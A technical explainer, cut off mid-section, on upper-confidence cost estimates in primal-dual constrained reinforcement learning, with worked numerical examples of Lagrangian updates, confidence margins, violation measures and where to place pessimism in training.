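# Pessimistic upper-confidence cost estimates in primal-dual constrained policy optimization

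## Constrained reinforcement learning when the cost is estimated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures something the designer wants to keep small, such as power drawn, lane markings crossed, or harmful answers from a chatbot. Training has to raise the reward while keeping the cost under a limit. A common method is to subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training.

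The training algorithm has only an estimate of a policy's true cost. If the estimate is too low, training can settle on a policy that appears to meet the cost limit but exceeds it. Some algorithms guard against this by adding a margin to the estimated cost, large enough that the sum is, with high probability, at least the true cost. This sum is a pessimistic cost estimate, which statisticians call an upper confidence bound. A related approach subtracts the margin from the limit instead.

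### The constrained problem

At each step the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, and it takes an action. It then receives a reward, incurs a cost, and lands in a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. These probabilities are the transitions. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is a run of H steps, and training lasts K episodes. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of one episode under policy π, and C(π) for the expected total cost. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem

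maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ τ,

where τ is the budget. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, study the version that matters most here: the agent starts out ignorant of the rewards, the costs and the transitions, and has to learn all three from noisy observations while already running policies in the environment.

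The smallest useful example has a single decision, so H = 1. Action A earns reward 0.2 at cost 0.1. Action B earns reward 1.0 at cost 0.6. The budget is 0.4. Always playing A is safe and poor, and always playing B is over budget, so the best policy has to randomize. If it plays B with probability p, then

C = 0.1 + 0.5p and R = 0.2 + 0.8p.

The budget requires 0.1 + 0.5p ≤ 0.4, which means p ≤ 0.6. Reward rises with p, so the best choice is p = 0.6, which earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

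This policy satisfies the constraint because its expected cost is exactly the budget of 0.4, even though in 60% of episodes it plays B and incurs a cost of 0.6. Someone who cares about individual outcomes needs a constraint on the tail of the cost distribution instead.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

With two actions it is easy to solve for p directly. A CMDP with many states is also solvable as a linear program, but Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this gets expensive when the state and action spaces are large. The alternative is to move the constraint into the objective. The Lagrangian is

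L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − τ), with λ ≥ 0,

and λ is the multiplier. Once λ is fixed, maximizing L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each step pays its reward minus λ times its cost (the term λτ is the same for every policy). So any existing method for the unconstrained problem will do. Training alternates between two updates:

- The primal update improves the policy π at the current λ.
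- The dual update sets λ to max(0, λ + η (Ĉ(π) − τ)), where η is a step size and Ĉ(π) is the estimated cost of the current policy.

The dual update raises λ when the estimated cost is over budget and lowers it when the estimate is under. Algorithms differ in how far they optimize the policy between dual updates. Liu and colleagues solve for the best policy at each value of λ, while Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, take a single gradient step before updating λ. Deep reinforcement learning usually uses a gradient method. For example, *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs a standard policy-gradient algorithm with a dual update based on the vehicle's average power draw in the latest batch of data. The dual update finds the weight on energy during training,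 so the engineer doesn't have to choose a fixed weight by hand for each vehicle and task.

In the two-action example, suppose η = 0.5, λ starts at 0, and the primal update picks the best action outright, choosing A in a tie. The agent plays B for the first sixteen episodes. Each one exceeds the budget by 0.2, so λ rises by 0.1 per episode until it reaches 1.6. There the two actions tie (0.2 − 1.6 × 0.1 and 1.0 − 1.6 × 0.6 both equal 0.04), the agent plays A, and λ drops by 0.15. From then on the agent cycles through B, B, A, B, A, with λ moving between 1.45 and 1.65. Three plays in five are B, which gives an average cost of 0.4 and an average reward of 0.68. These averages match those of the optimal policy, although no single episode in the cycle used that policy.

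### The multiplier as a price

The value λ = 1.6 can also be calculated without running anything. For a given λ, the best Lagrangian value any policy can achieve is the larger of L(A, λ) = 0.2 + 0.3λ and L(B, λ) = 1.0 − 0.2λ. The first rises with λ and the second falls, so their maximum is smallest where they cross. Setting 0.2 + 0.3λ = 1.0 − 0.2λ gives λ* = 1.6, where the value is 0.68, the same as the constrained optimum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that these two values always agree when the rewards are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget.

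The agreement is about values, so finding the right λ does not by itself produce the right policy. At λ = 1.6, every mixture of A and B has a Lagrangian value of 0.68, including "always B", which is over budget.

λ* is a price in a fairly literal sense. For budgets between 0.1 and 0.6 the best achievable reward in the example is 0.04 + 1.6τ, so an extra 0.1 of budget buys 0.16 of reward. Above 0.6 the budget no longer binds, "always B" is allowed, and the price is zero. Ding and colleagues prove the general version, that λ* gives the slope of the best reward as the constraint loosens. Practitioners read it off in the same way: in *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions from a knowledge graph, the multiplier on the token budget is the gain in accuracy from one more token.

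A price can be too high to be of any use, and a strictly safe policy is what rules this out. Call the policy π0 and its cost c0, with c0 < τ. The distance τ − c0 is the slack. Ding and colleagues give a short proof for a constraint of the form "utility at least b", and in terms of cost it runs as follows. Because the two optimal values agree, the best constrained reward R* equals the maximum of L(π, λ*) over all policies. That maximum is at least the score of π0, which is R(π0) + λ*(τ − c0). Rearranging,

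λ* ≤ (R* − R(π0)) / (τ − c0).

In the example, A is strictly safe with slack 0.3, so the bound on the optimal multiplier is (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 1.6, which is exact in this case. The Lagrangian adds λ for each unit of unspent budget, so at λ = 10 action A would gain 3.0 on top of its reward of 0.2. That total is far more than 0.68, the highest reward any policy within budget can achieve, so 10 cannot be the optimal multiplier.

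With a budget of exactly 0.1, there is no slack. Only "always A" is allowed, and every λ from 1.6 upward is optimal, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded. With a budget of 0.05, no policy is feasible. Even "always A" exceeds the budget by 0.05, so the dual update raises λ in every episode, without limit. A large pessimistic margin on the cost early in training, when data are scarce, can use up all the slack and make a feasible problem look infeasible.

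Assumptions about slack are common in this literature but vary in strength. Ding and colleagues assume only that a strictly safe policy exists, but use its slack to cap λ during training. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, do the same, with a cap of 4H divided by the slack. Müller and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the agent already knows a strictly safe policy and a lower bound on its slack. They consider this realistic in many settings, such as a race car that has to stay on the track, where driving arbitrarily slowly is strictly safe.

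### Where the estimate goes wrong

Ĉ(π) can miss the true cost for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

The simplest case is noise in the observed costs. In Liu and colleagues' setting, the agent sees the true cost of a step plus random error with mean zero. Averaging over repeated visits to the same state and action shrinks this error at a predictable rate, which makes it possible to compute a margin.

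Even when the cost of every step is known, the cost of a policy may not be, because it depends on which states the policy leads to. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to estimate them from counts of observed transitions, and an error at one step carries over into the predicted cost of all later steps. Counting is impractical in large state spaces, so algorithms train a cost critic, a neural network that predicts the cumulative future cost of an action in a state. The critic's error has no simple formula and depends on the network, the data, and how far the current policy has moved away from the policies that collected the data.

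Finally, there may be no cost signal to observe. The harmfulness of an answer, for example, can't be measured directly, so it has to be inferred from human feedback. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows how this inferred cost enters the dual update. The algorithm samples prompts and answers, collects repeated feedback on each answer, and averages it to get the cost estimate Ĉ. The sampling error in Ĉ has one part that shrinks with more feedback per answer and another that shrinks with more sampled answers. Systematic bias in the feedback is a worse problem because collecting more feedback does not reduce it.

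### Why errors in cost do more harm than errors in reward

If the agent overestimates both rewards in the example by 0.3, B still beats A by 0.8, and the solution is still p = 0.6 with λ = 1.6. If it overestimates only B's reward, at 1.2, the multiplier settles at 2.0 instead of 1.6, but p is still 0.6 because the budget determines p. If an error is large enough to put A's estimated reward above B's, the agent plays A all the time and earns only 0.2, but it stays within budget. In this example, no error in the reward estimates, however large, makes the solution exceed the budget.

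Now shift both costs down by 0.1, so that A appears to cost 0.0 and B 0.5. The agent solves 0.5p = 0.4 and plays B with probability 0.8. The true cost is 0.5, so the whole of the error has passed through into the violation. Nor does the dual update repair it. The estimated cost is exactly 0.4, the estimated excess is zero, and λ stays where it is. An error in B's cost alone does something similar:

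| Estimated cost of B (true: 0.6) | Probability of B | True cost (budget 0.4) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.60 |

Underestimating the cost by 0.1 makes the policy exceed its budget in every episode, while an overestimate of the same size lowers reward by 0.08. If staying within the budget matters, this difference is the main reason to use pessimistic cost estimates.

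Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an inaccurate reward estimate remains useful as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas the dual update compares the cost estimate with an absolute threshold. If a policy's true cost is 0.39, its estimated cost is 0.41 and the threshold lies between them, the dual update raises λ when it should lower it, and the next primal update then uses the wrong penalty weight.

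They also point out that the errors do not stay balanced. When λ is positive, the primal update favours actions with low estimated cost, so it tends to favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both truly cost 0.4, and each estimate is independently 0.3 or 0.5 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 0.3 three times out of four and averages 0.35. The critic then trains on its own predictions, so the bias can build up. Wu and colleagues checked this on a standard off-policy algorithm (one that learns from data collected by earlier policies) with a multiplier added. They compared the critic's predictions with the average cost over 100 test episodes and found severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) likewise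 identifies underestimated cost values as a key factor in violations during training.

Some evidence also comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) reports an experiment on choosing sequences of interventions under a budget, with controlled error added to exact quantities. Error in the costs left regret, the outcome lost relative to the best permitted choice, at 0.5 points but raised the violation to 14.0%. Error in the outcomes had the opposite effect. The experiment involved a one-off selection with a constraint on the tail of the cost and no training loop, so it supports the direction of the argued effect but is weak evidence of its size.

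### Three ways to count a violation

The policy πk used in episode k changes during learning, so "the algorithm satisfies the constraint" can mean quite different things.

Under the strictest reading, every episode must be within budget, so C(πk) ≤ τ for all K episodes. Because the agent learns from random data, this can only be guaranteed with high probability, and Liu and colleagues require a probability of at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the user picks. The signed total is the sum of C(πk) − τ over episodes, so an episode under budget offsets one over it. The positive-part total is the sum of max(0, C(πk) − τ), which counts only the excesses, so episodes under budget don't offset them. Müller and colleagues call these totals weak and strong, respectively, while *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) uses "hard" for the positive-part total.

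Here are four runs of ten episodes, each with a budget of 0.4:

| Expected cost per episode | Episodes over budget | Signed total | Positive-part total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 in turn | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 nine times, 0.6 once | 1 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.42 every time | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The alternating run is as good as the perfect one by the signed total, and it could alternate forever without that total growing. The positive-part total counts only the breaches, so it is higher for the alternating run. But as the last two rows show, it can be the same for one large breach and ten tiny ones.

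The appropriate measure depends on what the cost represents. If it is an electricity bill paid at the end of the month, the signed total seems right, and requiring every episode to meet the limit would waste reward. In other settings, a low cost in one episode does not make up for a breach in another. Zuo and colleagues give two examples: overloads that put mechanical or thermal stress on a power grid, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm.

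A bound on the positive-part total also limits how many episodes can be badly over budget, as Müller and colleagues observe. If the total is at most V, then at most V/x episodes can exceed the budget by x or more. For example, suppose the bound grows like the square root of K, a typical rate. Ignoring constants, the total over 10,000 episodes is at most 100, so at most 1,000 episodes, or 10%, can be over by 0.1 or more. Over a million episodes, the share is at most 1%. A bound on the signed total does not limit the number of such episodes.

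## Computing an upper confidence bound on the cost

### Counting visits

In the two-action example an episode is a single decision, so there are no transitions to learn. Suppose the agent has played one of the actions n times and averaged the observed costs to get ĉ, while the true expected cost is c. Liu and colleagues assume that the zero-mean noise in each observation has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, then gives

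P(|ĉ − c| ≥ x) ≤ 2 exp(−n x²).

Setting x to β = √(Z/n) makes the right-hand side 2 exp(−Z) for any n. So β is the margin, or bonus, and ĉ + β is an upper confidence bound on the cost. Quadrupling the number of visits halves β.

We still have to choose Z so that the bound holds for all the policies the algorithm compares and all the states they pass through at once. The bound also has to hold for every possible count n from 1 to K, because Hoeffding's inequality needs n fixed in advance, whereas the number of visits depends on the costs observed so far (an agent that sees low costs early on keeps coming back). Liu and colleagues handle this by imagining, for each combination of state, action and step, a list of K observations drawn beforehand, from which the agent reads the next entry at each visit. If the average of the first n entries is accurate for every n, the estimate is accurate whenever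 the agent stops reading.

The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is the union bound. The costs involve S·A·H·K combinations of state, action, step and count. The transition probabilities involve S times as many, since each possible next state has its own. Liu and colleagues therefore set

Z = log(16 S²AHK/δ).

Each cost estimate now fails with probability at most δ/(8S²AHK), so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ/(8S). Part of δ also covers failures in the reward and transition estimates and in the conditions on how fast visits accumulate, which the regret analysis needs. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of these failures happens. Liu and colleagues call this the good event. The guarantees apply only on this event, where every upper bound is valid in every episode.

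Asking for so much at once is cheap because of the logarithm. Ten times as many states add only 4.6 to Z.

With K = 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, Z is about 18 in the two-action example. Suppose the observed averages happen to equal the true costs, 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, and the agent fills the budget of 0.4 according to the pessimistic estimates:

| Visits to each action | Margin | Pessimistic cost of A, B | Probability of B | True cost | True reward |
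|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.52, 1.02 | no policy fits | – | – |
| 400 | 0.21 | 0.31, 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 1,600 | 0.11 | 0.21, 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 25,600 | 0.03 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The true cost stays below the budget by exactly the margin. After 100 visits, even the "always A" policy has an estimated cost above the budget, although its true cost is a quarter of the budget.

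### When the transitions are unknown

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains that an upper bound on the cost of every step does not by itself give an upper bound on the cost of a policy. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.3 to a hazardous state, where the next step costs 1, and otherwise to a state where it costs 0. If the agent lands in the hazardous state in 20 of 100 attempts, it predicts a cost of 0.2 when the true expected cost is 0.3. A margin for error in the individual costs would not help, because those costs are known exactly and the error comes from the estimated probability.

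Liu and colleagues handle this by enlarging the margin:

c⁺(s, a) = ĉ(s, a) + (1 + H·S) β(s, a),

where β now uses the number of visits to that state and action at that step. The 1 covers the error in the observed cost, and the H·S covers the transitions.

To see where H·S comes from, write P for the true transition probabilities and P̂ for the estimated ones. Let V(s′) be the true expected cost from state s′ to the end of the episode. The difference between the pessimistic cost of a policy, computed with c⁺ and P̂, and its true cost is exactly

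E[ Σₕ ( c⁺ − c + Σ_{s′} (P̂(s′) − P(s′)) V(s′) ) ],

where the expectation runs over episodes simulated with P̂. On the good event ĉ is at most β too low, so c⁺ − c is at least H·S·β. The inner sum has S terms. In each one the probability is off by at most β and the future cost V(s′) is at most H (costs lie between 0 and 1 per step), so the sum is at least −H·S·β. The two cancel, and the difference cannot be negative.

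The argument uses no property of the policy. This matters because the algorithm chooses its policy after seeing the data, and so favours policies whose costs are underestimated.

The enlarged margin is very large in practice. In a modest problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, Z is about 23.5. If the agent takes the same action in the same state at the same step in all 10,000 episodes, β falls to 0.048 and the margin is 101 × 0.048 = 4.9. A single step can cost at most 1, so this bound is uninformative. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 24 million visits, compared with 2,350 if the transitions were known. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented the algorithm that Liu and colleagues built on this estimate. They found the algorithm so pessimistic that it kept falling back on its known safe policy for long sequences of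 episodes.

The derivation is loose in several places. It assigns the same error β to likely and unlikely next states, and it bounds the remaining cost by H at every next state, even where that cost is much smaller. It also allows all S errors to be in the harmful direction, which isn't quite possible because the probabilities must sum to 1.

### Margins based on variance

An event that happens 1% of the time is easier to pin down, in absolute terms, than one that happens half the time, because the outcomes vary less. Bernstein's inequality takes account of this. Bura and colleagues use a version that estimates the variance from the data, and allow each transition probability an error of

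√(4 P̂(1 − P̂) L/n) + 14L/(3n),

where L = log(2SAHK/δ) is a logarithm like Z. Their pessimistic cost is ĉ, plus a Hoeffding margin for the cost itself, plus H times the sum of these errors over all next states. The first part of the error is small for unlikely states. The square roots of S probabilities that sum to 1 add up to at most √S, whereas S equal errors add up to S, and this is how the new margin improves the regret bound by a factor of √S.

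In the ten-state problem with 10,000 visits, the transition part of Liu and colleagues' margin is 4.8. The Bernstein version gives 3.5 if all ten next states are equally likely and 0.9 if the action always leads to the same state. Even 0.9 is close to the largest cost a step can have.

A variance estimate can also increase with more visits. If an action has led to the same state 1,000 times and then leads to a different one, the estimated variance rises from zero and the margin grows. The bound is still valid, but Yu and colleagues point out that a later step of the analysis needs the margin never to increase. They therefore replace the sum of errors with a slightly larger formula that depends only on the number of visits.

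Yu and colleagues also replace the factor 2H in the repaired margin with 8√H. Using the full H at every step assumes that the future cost is as uncertain as possible at each step of the episode. That can't be true of all the steps at once, because the variance of the episode's total cost limits the sum of the step-by-step variances. The new factor grows more slowly with H, but it is smaller than 2H only for episodes longer than 16 steps, and their margin has further terms. One of them contains 10⁴H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits, which comes to over three million in the ten-state problem after 10,000 visits.

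One can also drop the charge of H altogether and measure how much the choice of next state matters. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the expected future costs from there are 5.0 and 5.2, an error in the probabilities hardly changes the total. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use the bonus

c₁ √(Var · log(1/δ′)/N) + c₂ H log(1/δ′)/N,

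where Var is the variance of the estimated future cost over the next state, N is the number of recent visits and δ′ is δ divided by a polynomial in S, A, H and K. In the example the standard deviation is 0.1, where the cruder argument would use H.

The future cost is estimated from the same data as the transition probabilities, so the errors in the two are correlated. For a fixed multiplier λ, the primal update computes the policy backwards from the last step, so the future cost after step h doesn't depend on the transition data at step h. But λ can take a continuum of values, which a union bound can't cover, so the algorithm rounds λ to a finite grid after every dual update. It also subtracts the confidence bonus from a known cost and tightens the budget to compensate. Adding the bonus instead would give a pessimistic estimate.

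### Margins for linear features

When the agent rarely sees the same state twice, data from one state has to inform the estimate in another. The simplest way to arrange this is to describe every state and action by a vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, the features, and assume that costs and transition probabilities are linear in them. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, fit the unknown weights by regularized least squares and use the margin

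C √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), with Λ = I + Σᵢ φᵢ φᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over past observations. Their constraint keeps a utility above a threshold, so they subtract the margin. For a cost it would be added.

The matrix Λ records how much data there is in each direction of feature space. Suppose d = 2 and all 99 past observations have features (1, 0), so that Λ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An action with features (1, 0) gets a margin of 0.1C, even if the agent has never tried it. An action with features (0, 1) gets the full C, and one with features (0.6, 0.8) gets about 0.8C. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to the count-based margin C/√(n + 1).

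In the single-decision case, C = B + R√(d log(4K/δ)), where R is the scale of the noise and B is an upper bound on the length of the unknown weight vector. With transitions, C grows like d·H up to logarithmic factors and no longer depends on the number of states.

### Penalizing model uncertainty

Robots have continuous states, and their dynamics are seldom linear in hand-designed features. A model-based method learns to predict the next state and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) does this in an algorithm called SOOPER. It assumes that the next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise, where f is unknown. After n episodes, SOOPER has an estimate μₙ(s, a) of f(s, a) and an uncertainty σₙ(s, a). The plausible models are all functions within βₙσₙ of μₙ everywhere, where βₙ is a scaling factor, and they include the true f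 with probability at least 1 − δ.

The natural pessimistic estimate of a policy's cost is its cost under the worst plausible model. If f is among the plausible models, the true cost can't be higher. But finding the worst model means searching over a set of functions, which is intractable. Wendl and colleagues instead simulate the policy in the best-guess model μₙ and charge it

c(s, a) + w ‖σₙ(s, a)‖

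at each step. They show that the resulting total is at least the cost under the worst plausible model, provided that

w = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d) · βₙ/σ.

Here γ is a discount factor that makes a cost t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much, d is the number of state dimensions, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel, the function that measures similarity between states. (The paper uses the largest βₙ of the whole run.)

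The proof uses the same argument as the tabular one. The cost under any plausible model differs from the cost under μₙ by at most w times the total uncertainty along the simulated trajectory, so adding that amount to the cost is enough. The factor γ/(1 − γ) replaces H because it measures how much future cost a wrong prediction can affect. The noise appears in the denominator because a small error in the predicted state changes the outcome distribution less when the noise is larger.

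This bound is loose too. With γ = 0.99, four state dimensions, βₙ = 2, noise of 0.1 and C̄ = 1, w is 5,940. A model uncertainty of 0.001 then adds 5.9 to the estimated cost of a step, although the true cost is at most 1.

SOOPER has no multiplier and instead uses the penalized cost to decide when to hand control to a known conservative policy. On a remote-controlled race car, it stayed within its cost limit throughout training over five random seeds and by the end earned about twice the conservative policy's reward. The experiments replace σₙ with the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks, so they support the practical method but don't test the lemma.

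### Truncation

If each step costs at most 1, the steps after step h cost at most H − h in total, so any estimate above H − h can be truncated to H − h and still be an upper bound. Doing this at every step matters a great deal. In the ten-state problem, a state-action pair the agent has never visited has a margin of about 490. Without truncation, this margin would add 4.9 to the estimated cost of a policy that reaches the pair in 1% of episodes, which is half the largest total cost an episode can have. With truncation at every step, the pair adds at most 0.1.

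Kitamura and colleagues also clip their estimates from below at 0, because a regression can predict a negative future cost even when every cost in the data was positive. They note that the Lagrangian method can merge reward and cost only because a policy's total is a weighted sum of per-step numbers, with weights given by how often the policy reaches each state and action. Clipped estimates no longer have this form, so their algorithm instead mixes them inside the policy's formula and searches for a suitable mixing weight by bisection. The primal-dual algorithm in the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues leaves the primal update unclipped and truncates only the episode total that enters the dual update.

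Truncation can't supply information that the data lack. Two actions whose estimates both sit at the cap look equally dangerous, whatever their true costs.

### What the bound assumes

The bound's guarantee requires the model class to contain the true model. For the count-based bound, the state and action must determine the distribution of the cost and the next state, and this distribution must stay the same across episodes. With linear features, the features must capture everything relevant. Suppose two actions have the same features but true costs of 0.2 and 0.6, and 90% of the data come from the lower-cost action. The regression predicts 0.24 for both. As data accumulate, the margin around 0.24 shrinks towards zero, and the upper bound for the higher-cost action falls to less than half its true cost.

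SOOPER's guarantee has a similar dependence. Wendl and colleagues assume that f belongs to a class of functions whose complexity the kernel controls, and that the designer knows a bound on f's size within that class. If the designer sets this bound too low, βₙ is too small and the true dynamics may fall outside the plausible set. The maximum cost over the set may then be lower than the true cost.

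The assumptions about noise fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, biased or dependent. Suppose an action has zero cost except in one case out of 10,000, when it causes an accident with a cost of 2,000, so that its expected cost is 0.2. After 1,000 visits there is a 90% chance that no accident has happened yet. The average is then 0, the Hoeffding margin in the ten-state problem is 0.15, and the bound of 0.15 lies below the true cost. If a sensor reads 0.1 too low, the bound is valid at first, but once the margin falls below 0.1 (after about 2,350 visits) the bound is wrong and stays wrong. Biased human feedback has the same effect. If 1,000 readings share a single calibration error, averaging them doesn't reduce it, yet the formula still divides by 1,000. SOOPER's penalty also depends on the size of the noise, so if the designer assumes σ = 0.2 when the true value is 0.1, the penalty is half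 of what the lemma requires.

With counts or correct linear features, poor coverage (too few visits to some states and actions) makes the margin large, so the bound remains valid but is too high to be useful. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues runs the known safe policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. This takes at most on the order of H⁴S³A divided by the smaller of the slack and its square episodes, up to logarithms. In the ten-state problem with a slack of 1, that expression equals 50 million.

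Pessimism also reduces coverage. The agent avoids actions with large margins, so it collects no data on them and the margins never shrink. Bura and colleagues therefore pair the pessimistic cost with a bonus on the reward of rarely visited actions.

For neural networks, poor data coverage can make the bound invalid. An ensemble indicates uncertainty only where its members disagree, and they may still agree in regions without training data. If they agree on a wrong prediction there, the penalty is close to zero in the states where it should be largest.

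## Three places to put the pessimism

An upper bound on the cost affects training only when an update uses it, and updates can use it at several points. Here C⁺(π) is the estimated cost Ĉ(π) plus the bonus, C⁻(π) is the estimated cost minus the bonus, and R̂(π) is the estimated reward.

A pessimistic cost in the policy update gives

- policy update: choose π to maximize R̂(π) − λ (C⁺(π) − τ)
- dual update: λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĉ(π) − τ)).

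A pessimistic cost in the dual update gives

- policy update: choose π to maximize R̂(π) − λ (Ĉ(π) − τ)
- dual update: λ ← max(0, λ + η (C⁺(π) − τ)).

A tightened budget gives

- policy update: choose π to maximize R̂(π) − λ (Ĉ(π) − (τ − ε))
- dual update: λ ← max(0, λ + η (Ĉ(π) − (τ − ε))).

The ε in the last policy update doesn't change which policy is chosen, because it lowers every policy's score by the same λε. The tightening therefore acts only through the dual update. Accordingly, Liu and colleagues' primal-dual algorithm keeps τ in the policy update and puts ε only in the dual update.

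### The same margin in different places

Suppose the estimated costs in the two-action example happen to be exact, at 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, and the margin is 0.1. Training settles at the λ for which the policy update scores the two actions equally, and at the share of B for which the cost in the dual update equals the budget:

| Change to training | λ | Probability of B | True cost | True reward |
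|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Bonus on B, policy update only | 1.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Bonus on B, dual update only | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Bonus on B, both updates | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Bonus on A and B, both updates | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Budget tightened by 0.1 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

A bonus in the policy update alone leaves the final policy unchanged, because the dual update keeps moving λ until the plain estimate meets the budget, which cancels the extra penalty on B. This placement therefore doesn't protect against an underestimated cost. If B's estimated cost is 0.5 and a bonus of 0.1 in the policy update corrects it to 0.6, λ settles at 1.6, which is the correct value. But the dual update still uses 0.5, so the policy's true cost is 0.475, the same as without the bonus. However, the bonus does make the policy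 update pick the action with more data when two actions have the same estimated reward and cost.

The last two rows are identical because adding the same bonus b to every action in an H-step episode raises every policy's estimated cost by Hb, which is equivalent to tightening the budget by Hb. A bonus and a tightening differ when some actions have more data than others. The bonus then raises a policy's estimated cost according to how uncertain that cost is, whereas the tightening lowers the budget by the same amount for every policy, including those whose cost the agent knows well.

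### More pessimism can lower the price

In the table, adding a bonus to B's cost makes the algorithm more cautious but lowers the multiplier λ from 1.60 to 1.33. When the two actions tie, λ equals the extra reward from B divided by its extra cost in the policy update, which is 0.8/0.5 without the bonus and 0.8/0.6 with it. The bonus makes B count as using more budget per play, so each unit of budget yields less reward and λ is lower.

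If both actions have the same bonus, their difference in cost is still 0.5, and λ stays at 1.6. If only A has a bonus, the difference shrinks to 0.4 and λ rises to 2.0. The probability of B is then 0.5, the same as when only B has a bonus. So two runs with the same policy, true cost and margin can have multipliers of 1.33 and 2.0. A fall in λ after adding a cost penalty therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training has become less careful.

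### Why much of the theory subtracts the bonus

Many primal-dual algorithms with guarantees subtract the bonus, although adding it seems the obvious way to be careful. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give two requirements that lead to this choice. The best policy π* must satisfy the estimated constraint in every episode, and the estimated value of every policy must be at least as good as its true value.

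A pessimistic cost violates the first requirement. The best policy in the example, π*, plays B with probability 0.6. With a bonus of 0.1 on B alone, its pessimistic cost is 0.46, so the estimated problem excludes it. If the agent subtracts the bonus instead, then with high probability the estimated cost of π* is at most its true cost, and π* is allowed.

The requirements matter because of how the regret proof works. Write R̃ for the estimated reward with its own bonus added. If the agent runs the policy πₖ that is best in the estimated problem, and that problem allows π*, then

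R(π*) ≤ R̃(π*) ≤ R̃(πₖ).

The regret of episode k is therefore at most R̃(πₖ) − R(πₖ), the error in the estimated reward of the policy that the agent actually ran. Running it produces data on the states and actions that it visits, so this error shrinks. There is no such mechanism for a good policy that the estimated problem excludes, because the agent never runs it. (A primal-dual algorithm solves the estimated problem only approximately, which adds a further error to the bound.)

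Suppose a third action, D, has reward 0.5 and cost 0.2. Mixing D and B equally costs 0.4 and earns 0.75, compared with 0.68 from mixing A and B. The agent knows A and B well. It has tried D 450 times, so its cost estimate for D is right but has a margin of 0.2. At λ = 1.6, A and B both score 0.04. If the bonus is added to the cost estimate, D scores 0.5 − 1.6 × 0.4 = −0.14, so the agent never plays it, the margin stays at 0.2, and the agent keeps earning 0.68. If the bonus is subtracted, D scores 0.5 and the agent plays it.

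Optimistic costs lead to violations. Subtracting 0.1 from the costs of both A and B has the same effect as underestimating them by 0.1, and brings the true cost to 0.5. The margins shrink with more data, and for the primal-dual algorithms of Efroni and colleagues, the signed total violation grows at most like the square root of the number of episodes. But these algorithms have no mechanism to keep the cost below the budget while the margins are large.

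### Optimistic cost, tightened budget

The common hybrid, which Liu, Li and Yang also use, adds a tightened budget to make up for this. Its updates are

- policy update: choose π to maximize R̃(π) − λ (C⁻(π) − τ)
- dual update: λ ← max(0, λ + η (C⁻(π) + ε − τ)).

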